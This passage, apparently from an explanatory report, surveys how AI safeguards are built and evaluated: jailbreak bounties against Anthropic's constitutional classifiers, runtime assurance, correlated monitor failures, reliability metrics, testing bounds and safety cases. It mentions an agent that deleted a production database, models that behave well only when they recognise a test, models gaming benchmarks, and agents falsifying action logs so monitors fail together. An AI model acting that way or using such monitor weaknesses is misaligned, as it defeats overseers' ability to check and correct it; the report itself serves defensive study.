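Conformal prediction replaces the hand-picked threshold with one that carries a guarantee. Instead of one label, the system returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 90%. It needs some labelled examples that played no part in training. With 99 of them, the procedure is:

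1. Give each example a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to its correct label. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Say it is 0.85.
3. For a new input, return every label whose own score is at most 0.85, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives a new photograph 55% for cat, 30% for dog and 10% for fox, the set is cat and dog. The guarantee holds if the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest of the others. This is true even for a poor model, though its sets will be larger.

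A system can then act when the set contains a single label and ask for help when it contains several. But the 90% is an average over all inputs, so the system may be wrong more than 10% of the time when it acts. If half the inputs produce a single label and the larger sets always contain the right label, the system meets its guarantee even if 20% of the single labels are wrong.

The guarantee also fails when abstaining is most useful. It assumes that new examples come from the same source as the 99 calibration examples, which is no longer true after a shift. If a quarter of the new examples score above 0.85 on their correct label, the true coverage is 75%, and the user won't find out without new labelled data. An attacker who chooses the inputs breaks the assumption completely. Statisticians can correct for a shift by giving more weight to the calibration examples that most resemble the new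 data, but only if they know how the data have changed.

### Why text needs a different definition

Mądry and colleagues chose their set of allowed changes to capture which images look alike to people. Text has no equally simple measure of similarity. Adding the word "not" is a small edit, but it can reverse a sentence's meaning. A paraphrase can keep the meaning even if it replaces every word. A certificate that a model's answer stays the same after any three-word edit would therefore be undesirable, since many such edits should change the answer.

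The attacker's task also differs, because in the image problem the attacker can make only small changes to a given photograph. Someone trying to extract dangerous instructions from a chatbot can type anything, and the attempt needn't resemble an innocent request. There is also no single correct label to preserve, since many different answers could be good or harmful.

Research on language models therefore defines failure by the outcome. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focus on universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field and draw out detailed, specific answers. They argue that novices would need this reliability to carry out a long technical process because novices can't check the answers themselves. They grade each attempt by comparing the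 harmful detail in the reply with the detail that a model without safeguards provides.

### Filters around the model

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic added separate classifiers that check a language model's inputs and outputs. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) describes similar layers intended to prevent harm even if the core model has vulnerabilities. These include defences against prompt injection and methods for quickly patching a filter after a few examples of a new attack.

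To build constitutional classifiers, developers first write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted content, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then generates many example conversations of both kinds, and other programs translate, rephrase and disguise them. The developers train two classifiers on these conversations. One checks the user's input. The other estimates, at each step of the protected model's reply, whether the complete reply will be harmful, and can stop it midway. If the threat changes, the developers can edit the list and generate new training data.

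Sharma and colleagues tested two versions differently. For the first, a prototype, they offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak covering ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, too much for a usable product.

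The second version, designed to be practical, raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The refusal figure rests on only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase was larger for chemistry questions. In automated tests on chemical weapons questions, this version blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own safety training alone. The bounty hunters never attacked it. The 2025 results thus show that filters can resist months of human effort and that they can be practical to run, but no single system has yet been shown to do both.

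*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's successor to its earlier system, reports that further testing broke the older design because each of its two classifiers checked only one side of the conversation. Two of the attacks that got past the filters also made the protected model less accurate on difficult science questions, lowering its score from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. Since the loss varied so much, other attacks might well reduce accuracy less.

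The new design evaluates each reply together with the request that led to it. This improved robustness but cost 50% more than the old pair. Cunningham and colleagues then put a much cheaper check in front (in the final version a probe on the protected model's own activations), which passes only suspicious conversations to the expensive classifier. In live traffic that was about 5.5% of them. They ran bounty tests with eight questions on each design, and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five:

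| Design | Computing cost relative to the old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and reply together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in compute. If the old pair added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new system adds less than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 40-fold reduction, but they are comparing the new system with the second design, which used the most compute of the four. Compared with the old pair, the reduction is about 29-fold.

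Refusals fell by less than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the old pair refused only 0.073% of requests, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the filter ran alongside live traffic. Some of those requests may have been harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals could be lower.

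Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and nobody found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. It also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate is based on only one case. If the final system were exactly as weak as the two older systems, there would still be about a 15% chance that at most one of the systems' 14 combined vulnerabilities would be found in it. The tests also differed in their questions, rewards and the models being protected.

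A bounty also tests a system only against the people who take part. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design without the probe, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The filters cover only the subjects in their constitution, so they would not have stopped the PocketOS agent's delete command, which had nothing to do with weapons.

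## How are systems built to survive the failure of a part?

Adversarial training and filters make failures rarer but do not eliminate them. Engineers therefore also design the system around a model to keep working, or to stop without doing harm, after the model fails.

### Spares, safe states and backups

Early computer builders used redundancy to reduce errors by having three machines vote on the answer. If each machine is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together only about 0.03% of the time. Writing several versions of the same software separately offers less advantage, because the versions share a budget that could have gone into one good program. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on a paper of the same name by the computer scientist Lui Sha, reports Sha's conclusion that splitting resources in this way can raise or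 lower reliability. Sha thinks diversity matters less than having a simple, reliable core that handles the critical functions.

A fail-safe system defaults to a harmless state when a part fails. The classic example is a railway signal that turns red when its cable breaks. For an agent, a gate could refuse every risky command that a monitor hasn't approved, so that if the monitor crashes, the agent stops instead of running unwatched. Every monitor outage would also stop legitimate work. Some systems have no harmless state to default to, because they can't safely stop, such as an aircraft in mid-air.

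Graceful degradation means losing abilities step by step rather than all at once. For example, a company might cut its agents back to read-only access while the monitor is down. It also depends on how the agent itself responds to a failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant whose search tool returns an error. A robust assistant repeats the search, then tries another search engine, and notes in its report that a source was unavailable. A brittle one takes the error to mean that there is nothing to find, or makes up the missing content.

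Recovery restores a good state after a failure. It requires a copy from before the failure and a way to detect that the failure happened. At PocketOS, copies existed and the outage was obvious. A wrongly altered customer record is harder to recover from, because it may go unnoticed until the backups contain it too. Restoring a backup also cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email.

### A simple controller in reserve

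Sha (2001) describes a way to use a complex component without trusting it. In a doctoral dissertation that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) describes Sha's Simplex architecture as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sorting a list is the simplest example. A fast, unverified new program sorts the list first. A slow, verified program then checks the result and sorts the list again if the order is wrong. The final list is correct whatever the new program does, as long as that program can't change the items or run forever. In the worst case, the user waits about as long as the slow program takes.

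Control engineers apply the same idea to machines, under the name runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the usual parts: an unverified complex controller, a verified safety controller, a monitor that looks for imminent violations of safety limits, and a switch. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching rule as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

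u_act = u_des if φ(x, u_des) is in C, and u_b otherwise

Here x is the machine's present state, u_des is the complex controller's proposed command, and φ predicts the state one time step later if the machine executes that command. C is the safe region. If the predicted state lies inside C, the machine receives u_des unchanged; otherwise, it receives the backup command u_b.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second. It needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers 3 metres between checks. With 80 metres left, the complex controller can stay in control, because the car will still have 77 metres at the next check. At 77 metres, the safety controller must take over, because the next check would come at 74 metres, too late to stop. It brakes at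 once, and the car stops 2 metres short of the obstacle.

The safe region therefore includes only states from which the backup can still prevent harm, so it is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has yet gone wrong. Calculating it correctly requires an accurate description of the machine. If the brakes can slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second on a wet road, the car needs 112.5 metres to stop, and a monitor still set for 75 metres will act too late.

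Aircraft suit this method well. Auto GCAS, which automatically prevents fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its safety controller. The flight path is predictable from physics, a few numbers describe the danger, and one manoeuvre usually removes it. The main controller can be as complicated as its designers like. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argues that runtime assurance becomes more important as controllers adopt unverified methods such as machine learning.

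### Why a language agent has no clear safe region

A coding agent's "state" includes files, databases, stored credentials and other people's systems, and no equation predicts what a command will do to them. The call that deleted PocketOS's database would have been routine on a test copy. Sometimes the harm comes from what a message means, as when an email in ordinary words gives away a confidential plan. Harm can also build up over several steps that are each harmless on their own.

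The backup is also a problem. Doing nothing is often safe, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and no small verified program could finish the job. Using a second language model as the monitor could judge meaning better than fixed rules can, but that model would also be complex and unverified, so the system would lose the guarantee that made Simplex attractive.

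Engineers can draw safe regions around particular consequences that have exact definitions, such as a spending limit or a ban on deleting anything without a recent backup. This covers more than one might expect. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations in simulated airline customer service. A few lines of ordinary code could block any refund larger than the customer's payment, but couldn't check whether the customer was entitled to a refund at all.

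### Three layers that each miss 10%

When no single safeguard is guaranteed to work, developers use several. Suppose a harmful action has to get past three monitors, each of which misses 10% of such actions. If the misses are independent, 0.1% of harmful actions get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now add a common cause that blinds all three monitors in 2% of cases, perhaps a disguise that works on each of them. In the other 98% the monitors behave as before. The share that gets through is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times as much. The usual improvements hardly help:

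| Change to the system | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 2.10% |
| Add a fourth monitor with the same weakness | 2.01% |
| Cut each monitor's other misses from 10% to 1% | 2.00% |
| Halve the common cause, from 2% to 1% of cases | 1.10% |

Testing the monitors one at a time would not reveal the problem. Each would miss 11.8% of harmful actions, and a developer who multiplied the three miss rates would expect 0.16% to get through, about a thirteenth of the true figure. Extra layers can also block more harmless actions. If each of three monitors can block an action on its own and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, together they may block nearly 3%.

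The 2% figure is invented, but there is good evidence that language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so when the models share a developer or base architecture, or when each is accurate on its own. This makes it harder to choose monitors, because the best candidates may also make the most similar mistakes.

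Combining models from different companies helps less than it seems to, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen independent voters who were each right only 75% of the time would score about 98% by majority vote.

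These tests measure knowledge and forecasting rather than monitoring, so the size of the effect may be different for safeguards. But the likely reasons for it also apply to monitoring models, which learn from much of the same text and go through similar training. An attacker can also search for one disguise that fools them all. Three monitors that read the same account of the agent's actions can also fail together if the agent can falsify that account. Combining different kinds of layers is probably safer. A narrow access token, a model that reads the agent's commands and a person who approves deletions are unlikely to fail for the same reason, unless the person simply trusts the model's verdict.

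### Success on every attempt

Even without an attacker, an agent that usually succeeds may be hard to rely on. If it has a 90% chance of handling a request correctly, its chance of handling eight in a row correctly is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this called pass^k. The benchmark simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, the agent changes orders or bookings under a written policy, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, so it rises with k while pass^k falls.

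To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, count the c successes and calculate C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. For example, if an agent succeeds in three of four runs, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so its estimated pass^2 on that task is 50%.

The measure distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. An agent with a 90% chance of solving every task has a pass^8 of 43%. One that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%, and its owner can learn not to give it the kind of task it fails. Real agents fall in between. The later results below come from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks. The last column shows what the result would have been if every task had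 been equally hard.

| Model and test | One attempt | All attempts | All attempts, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench shop, 8 attempts | about 61% | about 25% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5, business tasks, 20 attempts | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3, business tasks, 20 attempts | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.002% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, business tasks, 20 attempts | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.0002% |

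All four models have scores far above the figures in the last column, so each reliably solves some of the tasks. Opus 5 reliably solves nearly half of the test, while Qwen solves most tasks some of the time.

Qwen solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but the test environment resets the database before each attempt. A real business would have to notice the failure and undo it before retrying. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid changes to the database, so the agent's closing message often contained no warning.

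Scores on such tests can be misleading. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, for any k, because an unchanged database is sometimes the right result. GPT-4o scored about 35% on a single attempt. The shop tasks in the table are less affected, since doing nothing scores only 6% on them.

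### Long tasks

The same multiplication applies within a task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

This assumes that any slip makes the whole task fail. If the agent notices and repairs half of its slips, its effective success rate per step is 99.5%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises to 61%.

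The calculation also assumes a constant risk at every step, and researchers disagree about that. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, plots agents' success against the time people need for the same tasks. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord observed that a constant risk of failure per minute of human work fitted METR's data well, which would give each agent a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. In 2026 he concluded instead that the risk falls as a task goes on.

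Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve can't settle how the risk of failure changes during a task, because it mixes tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry a 10% risk of failure at every step and the other half 0.1%. The average risk at the first step is about 5%. After 20 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, and the average risk among those still running is about 1.2%, although no task has become safer.

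Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, while independence predicted about 60%. In Zhao's analysis of an earlier METR release, the results for all five frontier models count against a constant or falling risk, and so against Ord's revised view. But this analysis relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and in the newer release the answer depends on how METR obtained its human times. Until someone tests the same task at several lengths, 37% is a reasonable planning figure, though not a forecast, for the chance of completing 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time.

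### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, made the broadest attempt so far to measure the reliability of agents separately from their average success. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research questions, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which an earlier audit had found errors.

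Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also rephrased the instructions, changed data formats, injected faults such as failed tool calls with 20% probability, and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

| Dimension | What it covers | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, similar actions and similar cost when a task is repeated | Little improvement |
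| Robustness | Accuracy kept after faults, format changes and rephrasing | Near the maximum for faults and formats, uneven for rephrasing |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches results | Better on average, but mixed at telling successes from failures |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how badly | Fewer violations, with rare severe ones remaining |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. *Princeton's AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the updated results, reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

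The direction of this finding is more convincing than its size. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety is left out so that an average can't hide rare disasters. Most agents already score above 0.9 on robustness, so a third of the overall score has little room to rise. A point of accuracy also isn't directly comparable to a point of reliability. On the tracker, accuracy runs from 16.7% to 80% and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, partly because an agent that usually fails can still be consistent. The metric for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. With five runs, an agent scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, and 0.36 if four succeed. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 on this metric, higher than ten of the other fourteen.

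The preprint also miscalculated this metric, giving zero to every task whose runs were not unanimous. In *New Paper*, an article about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan therefore reported consistency scores of 0.30 to 0.75. The corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87, and the four most accurate agents all score above 0.8. "Little improvement" may thus be too harsh on the best agents, at least on structured tasks. Li and colleagues' result for Opus 5, a newer model than any in the Princeton study, also suggests this. But consistency depends heavily on the kind of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a score of 0.84 on one of the two benchmarks and 0.61 on the other.

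Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they might be wrong. They don't expect the trend in their preprint to continue in a straight line, which would bring agents to full reliability in about three years, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Accuracy might also rise so far that the pattern of the remaining failures no longer matters. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they think that would take between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, which is difficult even to demonstrate. At 99.999%, a company whose agents completed a million tasks a day would still have ten failures a day.

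## How can anyone show that a safeguard works?

An agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks will almost certainly complete 1,000 test tasks without failing. One that fails ten times as often usually will too. To tell them apart, developers can run far more tests. They can also try to prove mathematically that certain failures are impossible, or write a structured argument that combines tests and proofs with facts about how people will use the system.

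### Testing and the 3/n rule

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can reject, with 95% confidence, any failure rate for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate they can't reject is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim a failure rate below 1%. To claim a rate below one in a million, they need about three million such trials.

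A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would take 4.7 million trials. If the developer retrains the model to remove the fault, the result is strictly speaking a new system, and the count of trials restarts at zero.

The acceptable failure rate depends on how often the system runs. A company whose agents take a million actions a day would need about 1.1 billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident of averaging less than one failure a year. That is as many actions as its agents take in three years.

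Developers can run many copies of a program at once, so three million ten-minute trials that would take 57 years on one machine take only three weeks on 1,000. Checking the results may be harder. If the checker notices only half of all failures, three million trials with no detected failures support an upper bound on the failure rate no lower than two in a million.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined much stricter requirements in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the 3/n rule requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running continuously. Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. Models that extrapolate from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs still need far too much testing. Multiplying the failure rates of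 separately written programs is valid only if the programs fail independently, and no feasible experiment can establish that at such low rates.

Their second point applies to layers of monitors. For three monitors, 300 trials of each without a miss are enough to show that each one misses fewer than 1% of harmful actions. Multiplying those rates suggests that all three together would miss fewer than one in a million, but confirming that would take three million trials of the combined system.

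### When the bound fails

The 3/n rule assumes that testers draw their cases at random from the cases that will arise in use. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure, which gives a bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. If only 30 of those tasks are long, the bound for long tasks is about 10%. If a fifth of the tasks in real use are long, the overall failure rate could be about 2%, twenty times the original bound.

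OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long-running tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. By the company's own account, improving the model's performance on these tests also made it safer in use. OpenAI now recommends that tests match the mix and length of tasks in real use. Tests built from past incidents may still miss kinds of failure that haven't happened yet.

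An attacker makes the problem worse. If one input in a billion gets past a filter, three million random tests have a 99.7% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly. Hostile testing therefore shows how much effort a safeguard has withstood, such as the 1,736 hours testers spent on Anthropic's newest filter. The 3/n rule can't convert those hours into a failure rate. The guarantees from randomized smoothing do cover every attack within their radius, but the radius is small.

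Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models whether transcripts came from tests. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, and people about 92%. Models have become much more capable since then, so 83% is probably out of date.

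Recognising a test doesn't affect the results if the model behaves the same way regardless. But suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no bound at all. Testers don't know which of these cases applies.

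Training can create the same difficulty without deliberate deception. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game those benchmarks.

According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's training guidelines, part of its work on safety cases, recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress. Tracking can detect that a model recognises a test only if the recognition leaves a visible sign. The guidelines also recommend hiding a model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that the reasoning stays useful to monitors.

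Safeguards outside the model are easier to test, because testers can tell a model to attack them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that teams of the company's strongest models continually try to reach the live internet from inside its training environment. Such a test relies on the models trying as hard as a hostile model would, but not on their behaving well when unobserved.

### What a proof covers

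Formal verification means proving that a mathematical description of a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. A small program usually checks each step of the proof. The proof covers every case that the description allows, including cases that nobody thought to test.

The braking car from the previous section is a simple example. At v metres per second, it needs v²/12 metres to stop. For every metre it travels while braking, v² falls by 12, so the stopping distance falls by one metre. The distance to the obstacle also falls by one metre, so the difference between the two stays the same. A car that begins braking with enough room will therefore stop in time from any speed, a conclusion that no finite number of test drives could establish.

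The proof assumes a dry road, so on a wet road it no longer describes the car, even though the algebra is still correct. The same can happen with software. Engineers could have proved that Railway's dashboard always gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but that proof would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent used the API instead of the dashboard.

Verified software has withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, cites this result from HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. The verified components included seL4, the small core of an operating system. But the work needed for a proof has tended to grow steeply with the size of the system.

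AI could reduce that effort, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. An untrusted model can search for the proof while a small, trusted program checks it. As in Sha's sorting example, the user doesn't have to trust the component that does the difficult work. As Ammann notes, trust then rests mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so people must check carefully that the specifications describe what they want and that the assumptions are true.

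The main obstacle to proving a language agent safe is specifying what "safe" means, since many of the harms it can do have no exact definition. In its sketches of possible safety cases, Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world "probably infeasible". Proofs are more promising for the safeguards around a model, such as the sandbox, the access controls and the system that approves payments.

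### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its designers hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper" that checks its output.

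In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to train specialised AI models. Its director at the time said in an interview with ARIA (2025) that he had expected to select no team for this work, because many of the capabilities it was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive without it. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the work into tools for modelling and proof. According to Ammann, who has since become director, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

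ARIA also cancelled a planned funding call for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to its programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*. It is now giving £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

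The new goal is more modest and probably more achievable. Verified software could give control researchers stronger barriers to place around an agent, but it would not show that the agent behaves well within them or has the right permissions.

### The parts of a safety case

Neither tests nor proofs show that a system is safe enough to use, since someone still has to explain why those particular tests and proofs are sufficient. A safety case sets out that explanation. Such cases have a long history in safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note in their contribution to the new debate about using them for frontier AI. A case has four main parts:

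- The **claim** states what is safe, for what use and under what conditions.
- The **argument** breaks the claim into smaller claims and explains why they are enough to support it.
- The **evidence** supports the smaller claims, for instance with test results, proofs or records of past use.
- A **defeater** is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the link between them. The authors have to answer it or admit that it stands.

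Anyone writing a safety case must also decide what counts as part of the system. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers draw a boundary around the parts they are responsible for and state the conditions in which the system will operate. They usually consider harm from intended use rather than from attacks.

Take an agent that handles refund requests for a small online shop. It receives 100 requests a day and pays out about £300 in total. Each refund passes through a gate, a short program that allows at most £30 per refund and £600 per day. The owner's main claim is that wrong refunds will cost the shop less than £3,500 a year. The skeleton of the case might look like this:

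| Smaller claim | Evidence | Defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can pay money only through the gate | Inspection of every credential on its machine | Someone later stores a payment key there | Rebuild the machine from a clean copy every night |
| The gate pays at most £600 a day | Proof about the gate's code | The payment company processes a request twice | Number each refund so that duplicates fail |
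| Fewer than 0.2% of ordinary requests lead to a wrong refund | No wrong refunds in a test on 1,500 past requests | Customers discover wording that wins undeserved refunds | Check 50 random refunds every week |
| The owner sees each day's total before refunds resume | A test in which the gate stayed shut until someone confirmed the total | The owner confirms it without looking | Require a written reason for any total above £400 |

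Ordinary mistakes affect at most 0.2% of the 100 daily requests, at £30 each, so they cost up to £6 a day, or about £2,190 a year. A day on which the agent goes completely wrong costs up to £600. If customers find a trick that makes one refund in ten undeserved, the shop loses about £30 a day. The weekly check has only a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of missing all of these refunds, so someone should notice within a week, after the trick has cost about £210. These losses add up to £3,000, which is below the £3,500.

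A critic could object that the calculation allows for only one disastrous day and one trick a year. The owner would then have to add evidence, lower the daily limit or weaken the claim. The case makes it easy to see where the two disagree, and the gate limits the loss even if the test on 1,500 requests proves misleading.

Cases for the most capable models can rely on few such limits. People use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so its operating conditions are hard to state. Control research also has to treat the model as a possible attacker. Long argues that applying the engineers' methods to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems.

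### How much confidence does a case deserve?

If the shop's owner is 95% sure of each of the four smaller claims, and the doubts are independent, the owner should be about 81% sure that all four are true. Anthropic expects a full safety case for a frontier model to run to hundreds of pages. If such a case depended on 100 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all were true would be 37%, the same as for the 100-step task. An argument with several independent routes to the same conclusion can provide more confidence, because if one route fails, the others may still support the conclusion.

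These percentages are hard to justify. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate them for an example safety case, based on the claim that a model lacked the ability to help with cyberattacks. They struggled to put numbers on their confidence, but trying to do so helped them improve the case. They proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first, and suggested replacing a panel of human experts with several language models that estimate the probability of each basic claim and revise their answers over several rounds.

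That procedure makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they could still be wrong. Language models often make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. The panel's estimates are most useful for finding the weakest part of an argument. Using them as the probability that a system is safe would be risky.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

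Most discussion of AI safety cases has concerned the decision to release a model, but a model can also do harm during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

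*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety rules for training runs. The documentation must cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. A colleague from outside the group that wrote it then prepares a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team must respond to this report. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run.

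Once training has started, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. OpenAI must also begin a plan to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole. The company says it will publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents.

Much of this is a system for finding defeaters and acting on them, which improves on a document that nobody reopens after approval. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express notes, and not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. In November 2026 OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that the new requirements were slowing its releases. It also described safety reviews at each stage from training to public release.

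The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks full compliance would put OpenAI far ahead of present practice, but doubts that completing the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on lists of risks, which can cover every known danger and still omit a serious one nobody has identified.

### When developers write their own cases

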